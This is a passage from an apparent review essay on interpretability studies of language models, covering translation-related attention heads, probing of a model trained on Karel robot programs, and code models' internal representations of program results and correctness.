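They compute this term with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. In the example, δ is −2 and H is −2, so the correction is −4, which equals the missing drop in M. On three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the head experiments, the uncorrected estimates for the five most important components were off by 20 to 53 per cent of the range of true effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also found only a weak relation between the estimates and the results of real patching (R² = 0.27).

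Zhang and Wang studied prompts that differ in a word or a name. Brinton and colleagues swapped whole sentences, which probably changes the heads' outputs more and makes the estimates less reliable. Their ranking is a reasonable list of candidates, but it may leave out important heads.

### Heads that pass on the source sentence

Three controls test whether the top heads respond to the match between source and translation:

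- In the first control, source and target are in the same language, so the "translation" is a copy of the source.
- In the second, the languages differ but neither source matches the target sentence.
- The third also has no match, and everything is in one language.

In Llama, the strongest head had an average effect of 1.08 in translation, 0.14 in copying, 0.20 with mismatched sentences in two languages and 0.05 with mismatched sentences in one. For the ten strongest heads, the effect in translation was larger than the effect with mismatched sentences in two languages, by a factor of 5.2 in Llama and 4.3 in Aya. The heads therefore do more than make any fluent French or Turkish text more likely.

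The top heads were in the middle of both models, in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and mostly in layers 15 to 20 of Aya. They were largely the same across all 56 translation directions, 42 of which don't involve English. Each head nearly always pushed the same way.

A model may not need the shared space to copy a sentence, because it has a simpler route. This would explain the small effect in copying, which otherwise seems to conflict with the hypothesis. If a model read every sentence into the shared space and wrote it out again, repeating an English sentence should use the same heads as translating it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have one set of heads for copying token by token and another for copying whole words by meaning. When they disabled the heads for meaning in Llama 2 7B, the model got worse at translating words and at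 giving English synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads instead, the model paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated.

### Do the same heads work in one language?

For each target language, Brinton and colleagues removed the ten attention heads that most favoured the correct translation, replacing their outputs with averages. BLEU fell for all eight languages in both models, roughly twice as much as when they removed random heads from the same layers. This result supports the ranking of heads without relying on attribution patching. On Global MMLU, removing the same heads also weakened the models' preference for the right answer over a wrong one, more than removing random heads did.

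The results for grammar are much weaker. In Llama, removing the translation-relevant heads lowered the preference for grammatical sentences by 0.092 on average, from 8.64, compared with 0.069 for random heads. In Aya, removing random heads lowered it more (0.045) than removing the translation-relevant heads (0.026). An effect no larger than that of random heads isn't evidence of a special role in grammar, although Brinton and colleagues stress that the direction of the change was the same in every language.

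Researchers have also looked for overlap using monolingual text. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by their importance for predicting Wikipedia articles in each language. About 1 per cent of the heads in Aya-23-8B were important in every language tested. Switching them off lowered the model's average score for summarising news articles from 78.5 to 66.2, while switching off random heads lowered it to 77.7. So some heads do serve many languages, but the important heads in this ranking were mostly in the lower layers, while Brinton and colleagues found theirs in the middle. The two groups may therefore have little in common.

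Even a complete overlap wouldn't show that a head holds the same content in both kinds of task. A head that fetches information from the relevant part of the prompt could help with both translation and multiple-choice questions without using a shared representation of meaning in either. To show shared content, a researcher would have to save the head's output while the model reads a monolingual text, patch it in while the model translates, and check whether the right concept appears.

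Feucht and colleagues patched attention heads to see whether a later piece of a word became more likely, such as "ax" in "w-ax-wing". If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word and not just its next token. Heads chosen this way mattered for both translation and English synonyms, which is better evidence for a shared store of word meanings than the results on multiple-choice questions.

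### Learning Xhosa without translations

To test the third prediction, Brinton and colleagues trained two existing models further on 100 million tokens, either of ordinary text or of paired Xhosa and English sentences. The ordinary text was 80 per cent Xhosa, with English, French and German making up the rest. The BLEU scores were:

| Model and direction | Before | Ordinary text | Paired sentences |
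|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Xhosa→English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya-3B, Xhosa→English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English→Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya-3B, English→Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, French→English | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |

Training on ordinary text improved Llama's translation from Xhosa into English 99 per cent as much as training on paired sentences did, and TinyAya's 73 per cent as much. From English into Xhosa, the figure for Llama was only 38 per cent, but both models still translated so badly in this direction that the differences mean little. Training on German or Thai, which Llama already handled well, led to no consistent improvement with either kind of text.

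The comparison also somewhat favours ordinary text. Only the ordinary-text training included French and German to stop the model forgetting them, and Llama's French-to-English score fell by more than four points after training on paired sentences. If training on paired sentences also damaged skills needed for Xhosa, the benefit of those sentences was larger than the table shows. Still, Llama gained eight points without training on any new translations, which is strong evidence that it could connect improved knowledge of Xhosa to an existing ability to translate.

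In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied where the ability to translate comes from by training small models from scratch on English and one other language. When they left out the roughly 2 per cent of documents that contained both languages, the average BLEU score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents with translations raised it to 20.2, while putting back only those that mixed the languages without translating raised it to 12.4. Scores for understanding and reasoning in each language barely changed.

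These models were competent in both languages but translated poorly between them, so competence in both languages isn't enough for translation. A shared space doesn't seem to be enough either. Shao and colleagues checked how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation. In a middle layer, the rate was 93.7 per cent with the bilingual documents and 92.5 per cent without them. For single words, removing the documents lowered the rate from 68.7 to 55.1 per cent. The finer matches that translation needs therefore depended more on bilingual documents than the sentence matches did.

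Brinton and colleagues limit their claim to fully trained models, so this result doesn't contradict it. The result does suggest that Llama's gains in Xhosa depended on earlier exposure to translations.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Lasnier et al. and Brinton et al. agree that a few attention heads have an outsized effect on translation and that models reuse them across language pairs. Both showed that removing these heads harms translation more than removing random ones. Brinton et al. also tested many translation directions that don't involve English, which makes it less likely that Lasnier et al.'s results depend on English being one of the languages.

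But the studies identify different kinds of heads. Lasnier and colleagues changed the examples while keeping the sentence fixed, so they found heads that convey the task. Brinton and colleagues found heads that convey the sentence's content, because they varied the sentence and used the same examples throughout. The selection method can greatly affect which heads rank highest. When Lasnier and colleagues checked the top five heads from an earlier study of word translation in Llama 2 7B, four were language heads.

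Researchers also disagree about how specialised translation is. Lasnier and colleagues describe dedicated heads for its two subtasks, while Brinton and colleagues argue that models mostly reuse general machinery. The steering results support some specialisation, because the translation heads' vectors made the model translate English sentences into other languages instead of just repeating them. But Lasnier and colleagues didn't test the heads on monolingual tasks such as paraphrasing, so they can't conclude that the model uses them only for translation.

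Both accounts could be right if a model has a few specialised heads that set the task and the language, and more general ones that supply the content. The main experiments on heads used different models, so it isn't known whether the two sets overlap. Running both methods on one model would show whether they do. If the heads are divided this way, patching the content heads from one sentence into the translation of another should change the translation's meaning, while patching the language heads should change only its language.

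## Whether a model trained on robot programs tracks what they do

Researchers can check a program's meaning exactly by running it, which they can't do with a sentence. In 2024 two computer scientists at MIT used programs to test the well-known objection that a language model trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

### The argument that form can't teach meaning

The best-known version of the objection comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. A model that only predicts text receives only form. They compare it to a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's replies. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander asks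 how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it doesn't know what a stick is. Given a similar plea, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chat models do far better, but better answers alone don't settle the argument, because it is about what the training data contain.

Their example for programs is a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They argue that the model would fail if asked to run a program, because nothing in the code explains how to execute it. For Java, they equate a program's meaning with what it does, defined as the function from its inputs to its outputs, regardless of its author's purpose.

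Real code often includes tests, such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how much such assertions could teach an ideal learner. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a correct answer. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic without variables, these answers are enough for the learner to give equal expressions the same representation. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string equal to it, so "2+2" and "4" get the same number.

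Variables can make the task impossible. Consider programs of this kind:

```
def leq() -> bool:
    return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

M is a hidden constant, which may be infinite, and the number before it varies from program to program. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals `True` when that number is 10, 100 and 1,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case `leq()` would be false for 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M just above the largest number it tried will fit all the answers.

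The proof sets a strict standard because the learner must be right in every context, however large the number. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have an upper limit, a binary search finds M quickly. A person who had only the assertions couldn't determine M either, so the theorem doesn't show a difference between people and language models. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature", because they knew of no decisive argument on either side.

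### Five operations and half a million random programs

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked at what a real model learns. They used Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Each grid had eight rows of eight squares, with obstacles on some squares and markers on others. The programs used five operations:

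- `move` takes the robot one square forward, unless an obstacle is in the way.
- `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it by 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add a marker to the robot's square or remove one.

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example listed the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, square by square, followed by the program. No example included a grid from the middle of a run.

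The pairs of grids work like unit tests, so the experiment differs from the Java example, in which the model has no inputs or outputs. It tests the narrower claim that a learner needs a built-in ability to interpret tests. Jin and Rinard's model had no such ability, because they started a 350-million-parameter transformer from random weights and trained it only to predict the next token.

### What the probe has to predict

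Operational semantics defines what programs mean through rules for how each operation changes the program state. Applying the rules one operation at a time gives a trace, the list of states the program passes through. Abstract interpretation keeps only some properties of each state. For example, the signs of two nonzero numbers are enough to determine the sign of their product. Jin and Rinard kept three properties of the robot: its position relative to the start, its direction, and whether it faces an obstacle.

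Suppose the robot starts out facing east, and the only obstacle nearby is two squares ahead of it. Here is the trace of `move`, `turnRight`, `move`, with positions given as steps east and steps north:

| After | Position | Direction | Facing an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | East | No |
| `move` | (1, 0) | East | Yes |
| `turnRight` | (1, 0) | South | No |
| `move` | (1, −1) | South | No |

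The specification gives the grids for the top and bottom rows. The probe also has to recover the rows in between. Its input is the model's hidden states, which Jin and Rinard saved while the model wrote its program and then averaged over all layers.

Jin and Rinard paired each hidden state with the program state that follows the operation the model is about to write. The hidden state from which the model picks `turnRight` is therefore paired with the row in which the robot already faces south. They call this the current state, although the text so far ends with the first `move`. To predict it correctly, a probe needs information about both the robot's situation and the next operation. Information about the next operation should be easy to find, since the model computes its next token from the same hidden state.

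### From repetition to working programs

Jin and Rinard tested the model on 10,000 new specifications and counted a program as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right results. They distinguish three phases of training:

| Phase | Part of training | Programs written | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | First half | Highly repetitive | About 10 |
| Syntax acquisition | Third quarter | Increasingly varied | 10 to 25 |
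| Semantics acquisition | Last quarter | About as varied as before | 25 to 92.4 |

About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every specification with nine `pickMarker` operations. By the end, its programs were mostly correct. The specifications came from random programs, which can contain unnecessary steps. The model's programs were shorter on average, so it wasn't just imitating the programs in its training text.

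Probe accuracy was lowest in the middle phase and then rose along with the share of correct programs. In the second half of training the two were closely correlated, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the probe. I don't think this correlation is strong evidence, because any two quantities that improve steadily over the same period will correlate, and Jin and Rinard saved the hidden states about every 5 per cent of training, which leaves roughly ten data points from that half.

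At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2 per cent on the current state, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1 per cent, and one with two hidden layers scored 82.3 per cent. Each score is the geometric mean of the accuracies for position, direction and obstacle.

These scores are hard to judge without a yardstick, because some of the answers are easy to guess. With only two possible answers about the obstacle, always giving the more common one is right at least half the time. And since only one operation in five is a `move` in a random program, the guess that the robot is still at its starting square would be right at least 80 per cent of the time after one operation. The linear probe scored 85.0 per cent on position at that point. (The model's own programs aren't random, so the comparison is rough.)

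The scores help to rule out the possibility that the model only recalls grids it has seen. The training programs had at least six operations, so the state after one to five operations never appeared as a result in the training text. The largest probe still got the direction right 87 to 89 per cent of the time for these states, about as often as after six operations. The linear probe showed some sign of recall, as its accuracy on direction rose from 51.5 per cent after five operations to 59.9 per cent after six.

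### Changing what the operations mean

A more serious worry is that the hidden states contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far. A probe could then learn Karel's rules from its own training labels and work out the robot's position itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't test it. Random labels for program states would follow no rules, so no probe could derive them from a list of operations, and it would fail on the control even if such a list were all the model had. Jin and Rinard needed labels that were wrong for the model but just as systematic as the real ones. They proceeded as follows:

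1. Keep the programs that the model wrote and the hidden states saved along the way.
2. Give the operations new meanings.
3. Run the same programs on the same starting grids under the new rules, which produces a new trace.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new trace from the old hidden states.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

If the hidden states hold only a list of operations, a probe should learn the original and new rules about equally easily. If they hold the robot's actual position and direction, a probe for the new rules has to convert these into those the new rules would give, which should lower its accuracy somewhat. The model is never given the new rules, whereas benchmarks such as *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) and *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) state altered rules in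 the prompt.

Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings. "Flip" swaps `turnLeft` and `turnRight` and leaves the rest alone. "Adversarial" changes everything: `move` now turns the robot left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` turns it right, `pickMarker` turns it right and `putMarker` turns it left. The example program then has these traces:

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
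| `move` | (1, 0), east | (1, 0), east | (0, 0), north |
| `turnRight` | (1, 0), south | (1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, −1), south | (1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

The probes lost accuracy under both sets (the drops come from unrounded figures):

| Probe | Original (%) | Flip (%) | Drop | Adversarial (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
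| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the original meanings, and they reject the syntactic record hypothesis. But the drops are small for the largest probe. It scored 82.3 per cent on the real rules and 76.1 per cent on scrambled rules, which there is no reason to expect the model to represent. Most of the score on the real rules is therefore not evidence that the model tracks the robot. For the state after the last operation already in the text, which is the purest test of tracking, the largest probe dropped by only 1.7 points under flip and 3.2 under adversarial.

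Both hypotheses predict a small drop under flip. Without obstacles, swapping left and right mirrors the robot's path, so a probe that finds the real position can easily convert it to the mirrored one. The adversarial rules are different enough to rule out such a simple conversion, but they may also be harder to learn.

### Repairing the control

Jin and Rinard raise this problem themselves in a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024). `putMarker` and `pickMarker` don't affect the three properties under the original rules, but they turn the robot under the adversarial rules. The new probe therefore has to account for more turns, so its accuracy might have dropped regardless of what the hidden states contained.

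The follow-up points out a second flaw. The prompt included the resulting grids, and the model had chosen its operations to produce them under the original rules. A correct program's last state was therefore already in the prompt, so a hidden state that only copied it would help the original probe but not the new one. In a side experiment for the first paper, Jin and Rinard had replaced the resulting grids with empty ones and made the model follow the random programs. The drop under flip then shrank to at most 0.7 points for any probe, while the adversarial drop for the state after the last written operation was still between 4.8 and 15.1 points. Most of the original flip effect probably came from the resulting grids in the prompt.

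The ideal control would involve a second model, trained in a world where the operations really do have other meanings. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe for rules B on a model trained under rules A, with R for the real rules and N for the new ones. The contribution of the model's training is then

acc(R, R) − acc(N, R)

which requires training a new model. Retraining only the probe gives

acc(R, R) − acc(R, N)

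Jin and Rinard prove that if the new rules are no harder than the real ones, in a precise sense they define, the second quantity never exceeds the first. Any drop is then evidence that the model learned something about the real rules.

To meet this condition, they rotated the meanings of only three operations, so that `turnRight` meant turn left, `turnLeft` meant move and `move` meant turn right. They also used random programs of 1 to 15 operations instead of the model's own, and replaced the resulting grids with copies of the starting grids. These are the approximate results:

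| States probed | Probe | Accuracy under real rules (%) | Drop under new rules (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 operations | One hidden layer | 48 | 12 |
| After 6–10 operations | Two hidden layers | 51 | 15 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 operations | One hidden layer | 52 | 4 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 operations | Two hidden layers | 58 | 7 |

The drops are better evidence than the accuracies, which are much lower than before, perhaps partly because the model had to process prompts unlike those it trained on. The drops are positive for all the probes, including the linear one, and here the larger probe has the larger drop. They are smaller for program lengths that the model never saw in training, even though the probes were more accurate on those, so the accuracies alone would be misleading about where the model's knowledge is better.

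When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right in the new design, the drop was around zero. They attribute this to the mirrored paths and argue that one positive result from a valid control is enough. This is fair, because a probe that mirrors the real position would also show no drop. But the evidence for tracking then comes from the rules that change `move`. It supports the modest claim that the hidden states contain some information about the robot's real course that a list of operations wouldn't provide.

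### What the model "intends"

In the first paper, Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two operations beyond the current one. They write that the results suggest the model encodes what it "*intends* to say ahead of its generation". Their baseline takes the true current state and assumes that nothing changes:

| Method | Current state (%) | One step ahead (%) | Two steps ahead (%) |
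|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Repeating the current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

One step ahead, none of the probes beats the baseline. Two steps ahead, only the largest does, by 1.7 points.

The baseline has an advantage, though, because it starts from the true current state, which the probes can recover only imperfectly. If the largest probe recovered the current state and repeated it, and its errors were independent of whether the state changes, it would score about 82.3% × 83.9% ≈ 69 per cent one step ahead and 62 per cent two steps ahead, plus a few answers that were correct by chance. It scored 79.2 and 77.3 per cent, so the hidden states probably contain some information about what comes next.

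This information about future states may come from the prompt rather than from a plan. The prompt shows where the robot has to end up, and near the end of a program the future states are close to that goal. A probe could do well at predicting states two steps ahead from a copy of the goal grids, which would reveal the user's specification but not how the model will meet it.

Another of Jin and Rinard's comparisons partly avoids this problem. They made the model follow the random program used to create each specification instead of its own choices. Both programs usually produce the same final grids, but the probes were less accurate on the random programs, especially for current and future states. So the hidden states seem to fit the model's own continuation better than a different program with the same result. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since no model could predict the unnecessary steps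 in a random program.

Even a perfect result would show only that the model's hidden states anticipate the next few operations in its own output, not that they represent why somebody wanted the program. Jin and Rinard's programs have no purpose beyond their specifications, because a random generator wrote them. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) extends this kind of probing to agents that edit software over dozens of steps, and uses runs of at least 50 steps to test how far ahead a probe can predict.

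### What the Karel model leaves open

Jin and Rinard removed loops and conditionals from Karel, so every program runs from top to bottom and each operation produces exactly one new state. In ordinary code, a line may run many times or never, so it has no single corresponding state. The model was also small and trained only on Karel programs. Code models trained on millions of programs and their documentation may learn what programs do in other ways.

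The biggest gap is that Jin and Rinard never changed the model's hidden states, so they can't show that it uses the robot's position to choose the next operation. Rinard calls this an open question in the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*. The experiments don't fully support the article's headline.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) uses a design that could close the gap. Its models solve cube puzzles, and linear probes find the directions in their hidden states that represent the cube. The researchers replace this representation with that of another cube, which is equally far from solved but shares no good next move with the first, and check whether the model now prefers a move that suits the new cube. For Karel, one could replace "facing east" with "facing north" and check whether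 the model turns the robot accordingly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) removes information instead of replacing it. Its models have to infer a map from the prompt, and the researchers repeatedly remove whatever a probe can find about which places are neighbours.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on a model's hidden states, using a simpler kind of program. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, some irrelevant to the answer. The model had to give the value of one variable, which could take up to four steps to trace, and it did so with over 99.9 per cent accuracy.

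To see how it did so, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another number, saved the resulting hidden states and patched them into the original run one position at a time. In many programs, the positions where patching changed the answer followed the chain from the 8 to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and finally to the end of the query. A few attention heads were mostly responsible for passing the number along. These results are evidence that the model uses the values it holds. The Karel study has no such evidence for its model.

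The same model also used shortcuts. Midway through training it got 56 per cent of the answers right, largely by giving the number on the first or second line, where long chains tend to start. The fully trained model still used a shortcut when the answer was on the first line of a program with a longer chain, copying the number straight to the end of the query in an early layer. Otherwise it followed the chain, although patching could trace the number only partway through the longest chains.

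Even a model that tracks every state correctly may not run a program step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models of several sizes and designs to follow a row of objects through a series of rearrangements. A step-by-step method would compute the order after the first rearrangement, then after the second, and so on, with each step needing another layer. Li and colleagues found no evidence of this in their probing and patching experiments. Instead, the models combined neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combined the results:

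a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so covering eight rearrangements takes three layers. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar method to find the right one. Chance largely determined which of the two methods a model learned, and the two methods weren't equally reliable on long sequences.

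With the grouping method, the hidden state at every position ends up containing the correct order at that point. A probe would therefore recover the complete trace, just as if the model had computed each state from the one before. Robot operations can be grouped too (two right turns make an about-turn), so the Karel model might also work out the robot's position without simulating each move in turn. Jin and Rinard's probes couldn't show whether it does, because averaging the hidden states over all layers removes information about the order in which the model computes things.

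## Whether code models hold a program's result and know if it is correct

Jin and Rinard trained their Karel model only on robot programs, and they never tested whether it used the information their probes found. Other researchers have since studied models trained on real code. Some have tested whether these models work out what a program returns, while others have looked in the hidden states for signs that a program does what someone requested. Correctness in this sense is harder to represent because it depends on the request as well as the code.

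### Two readings of one hidden state

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave sixteen models short Python programs and had them predict the result. They did most of the detailed work on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model with 28 layers from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is one of the programs, shortened and with different variable names:

```
p, q = 3, 4
for turn in range(4):
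    p, q = q, p + 1
# The value of p is "
```

Each pass through the loop sets p to q and q to the old p plus one. The pair (p, q) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the result is 5. The prompt stops after the opening quotation mark, so the answer is the next token. Every program has a one-digit answer, which Chen and colleagues checked by running the program.

The program also has an unrolled version, which repeats the line `p, q = q, p + 1` four times instead of using a loop. Loops and unrolled loops are two of six families, each with 4,050 programs. Programs in the other four pass a value along unchanged, do arithmetic, choose between branches, or call functions inside functions.

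Chen and colleagues read the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer in two ways. The first was a linear probe that classified the state as one of the ten digits or as "no single digit". They trained the "no single digit" option on similar programs with longer answers, so that the probe didn't have to output a digit in early layers. They call the answer available when the probe is right.

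The second reading relies on the model's own layers:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the last token's hidden state after one layer.
2. Run it on a prompt that contains only the final comment, without the program.
3. After the same layer, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Subtract the logits that the comment produces on its own.

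The last step is necessary because the comment alone strongly favours the digit 1. The remaining layers have no access to the program, so the saved state must contain either the answer or everything needed to finish computing it. The answer is ready at the first layer where both readings are correct. Chen and colleagues call the stretch between availability and readiness "brewing".

### One program through the layers

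Here is a typical course for the program above. The individual readings are invented, but the layers at which they change follow the averages for loops across the sixteen models, scaled to 28 layers:

| Layer | Probe | Remaining layers without the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No single digit | 4 |
| 3 | 5 (available) | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 (ready) |

Across all families, brewing lasted an average of 10.7 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, or 38 per cent of the network's depth. The averages for the sixteen models ranged from 24 to 42 per cent.

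These figures depend on how Chen and colleagues define the two landmarks. Readiness requires the probe to be right as well, so the gap can never be negative, even though the probe succeeded first, or tied, for only 74.2 per cent of programs. Availability begins at the first layer where the probe is right, but the probe may be right by luck, especially because some digits are more common than others. The average gap stayed at about ten layers when Chen and colleagues required three correct layers in a row. This requirement rules out isolated lucky guesses, but a probe that keeps predicting a common digit could still meet it.

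A linear probe can also do some of the arithmetic itself. Suppose a program adds 2 and 3, and the hidden state contains both numbers along separate directions but not their sum. The probe can add the two with its weights, which gives a total s, and assign each digit k the score

2ks − k²

This equals s² − (k − s)², so it is highest when k equals s. With s = 5, the digit 5 scores 25, while 4 and 6 score 24. The answer would count as available before the model had added anything, so some of the brewing may be the model computing the answer rather than converting a finished answer into a form it can use.

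### Four ways a computation can end

Chen and colleagues sort the programs with an available answer into four outcomes:

- Resolved: the answer becomes ready, and the model gives it.
- Overprocessed: the answer becomes ready, but the model gives a different one.
- Misresolved: the answer never becomes ready, and the second reading settles on one digit, a wrong one, in the last quarter of the layers.
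- Unresolved: the answer never becomes ready, and the second reading doesn't settle on any digit.

The shares for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in per cent, vary widely between families:

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Branches | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
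| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

Models fail on harder programs in different ways, which accuracy alone would not distinguish. When arithmetic programs went from two steps to four, the resolved share fell from 42.6 to 12.6 per cent and the overprocessed share rose from 25.4 to 47.5 per cent. When function calls went from one level deep to three, the resolved share fell from 61.1 to 2.5 per cent, and most of the failures were unresolved.

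"Ready" is a stricter standard than "usable by the model", because the second reading prevents the later layers from attending to the program, as they can in an ordinary run. Among the programs whose answer never became ready, the model still gave the right digit 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. For programs that only pass a value along, the rate was 41.1 per cent.

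Chen and colleagues also put early hidden states back into later layers of the same run. For overprocessed programs, they used the state from the layer where the answer became ready:

h̃ = 0.7 h_later + 0.3 h_ready

Two layers further on, this corrected 47.8 per cent of the wrong answers on average, but only 60 per cent of the arithmetic programs that the model had already solved stayed right. For unresolved programs, they mixed the state from the layer where the probe first succeeded into a layer near the end. This corrected 22 to 38 per cent of the answers, depending on the family, while 84 to 100 per cent of the answers that were already right stayed right.

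These interventions are better evidence than the probe's accuracy is that early states contain something the model can use. But any disturbance will sometimes turn a wrong digit into the right one. Mixing in a state from an unrelated program would show how often that happens.

### Why repeated lines are harder than a loop

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved fewer unrolled programs than looped ones, even though unrolled programs would seem easier because the model doesn't have to count passes through the loop. The answer became available at about the same depth in both forms, but it became ready less often in the unrolled one.

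To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared loop and unrolled versions of 107 programs that, like the example, update two variables. Up to layer 21, the hidden states favoured the right answer about equally in both versions. After that, they favoured it more in the loop version, and the feed-forward blocks accounted for the difference. Copying the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 82.6 per cent of the gap in the right answer's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying one block's output from an unrelated program closed 29.5 per cent of the gap and corrected none.

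The transfer shows where the difference is but doesn't explain it. Both programs in a pair return the same digit, so the copied outputs may just contain a stronger signal for that digit. Copying from a donor program that performs different steps but also returns 5 would show whether the shared steps matter. Chen and colleagues limit the finding to this model and this type of program. In a related analysis of late errors, attention mattered more in some model families and feed-forward blocks in others.

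### From a result to its correctness

The two readings also help predict whether the model will succeed. Chen and colleagues combined three measurements from the last quarter of the layers: how strongly the second reading favours one digit, how similar the two readings' probabilities are, and how often their top choices agree. The combined score, which doesn't use the right answer, separated resolved programs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

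Predicting whether a model's own code is correct is a different task from predicting what the code returns. The result depends only on the code and its inputs, but correctness also depends on whether what the program does, the second sense of meaning, matches what its author was trying to achieve, the third. Researchers use a set of tests to represent that purpose and count a program as correct if it passes them all.

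Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in hidden states that separates correct from incorrect programs for the same task. In its simplest form, such a direction v is the same kind of difference of averages as a steering vector, and a program's score is its position along v:

score = h·v / ‖v‖

In four models, the researchers' direction ranked programs by correctness better than either the probability the model assigned to the code or the confidence it output when prompted.

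A later paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), describes one of the cases. The task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a model had instead written a loop over the odd positions. The direction correctly ranked the benchmark's solution above this attempt. But the paper points out that the two programs also differed in structure, variable names and how they tested for odd numbers. Every pair used to find the direction consisted of a benchmark's solution and a model's failed attempt, so the direction may partly distinguish two styles of writing code.

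In this later paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 combinations of method, model and data. The models had to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. On BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python tasks, the original method was right about 40 to 43 per cent of the time, and the best one 71 to 77 per cent. Scores fell when the researchers computed the direction from other data. For Mistral-7B, the best method's score dropped from 73.5 per cent to 36.3 per cent with a different benchmark, and to 24.6 per cent with training tasks written by a language model.

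### Sparse autoencoder features for failing code

A single direction may mix several properties, which sparse autoencoders are meant to separate. A hidden state often has only a few thousand numbers, but a model probably represents many more properties than that, so it has to store them in overlapping directions. One number may then respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text.

The autoencoder first expands a hidden state x into a much longer list of features, then rebuilds x from the few that are active:

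z = xW_enc + b_enc

a_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

x̂ = aW_dec + b_dec

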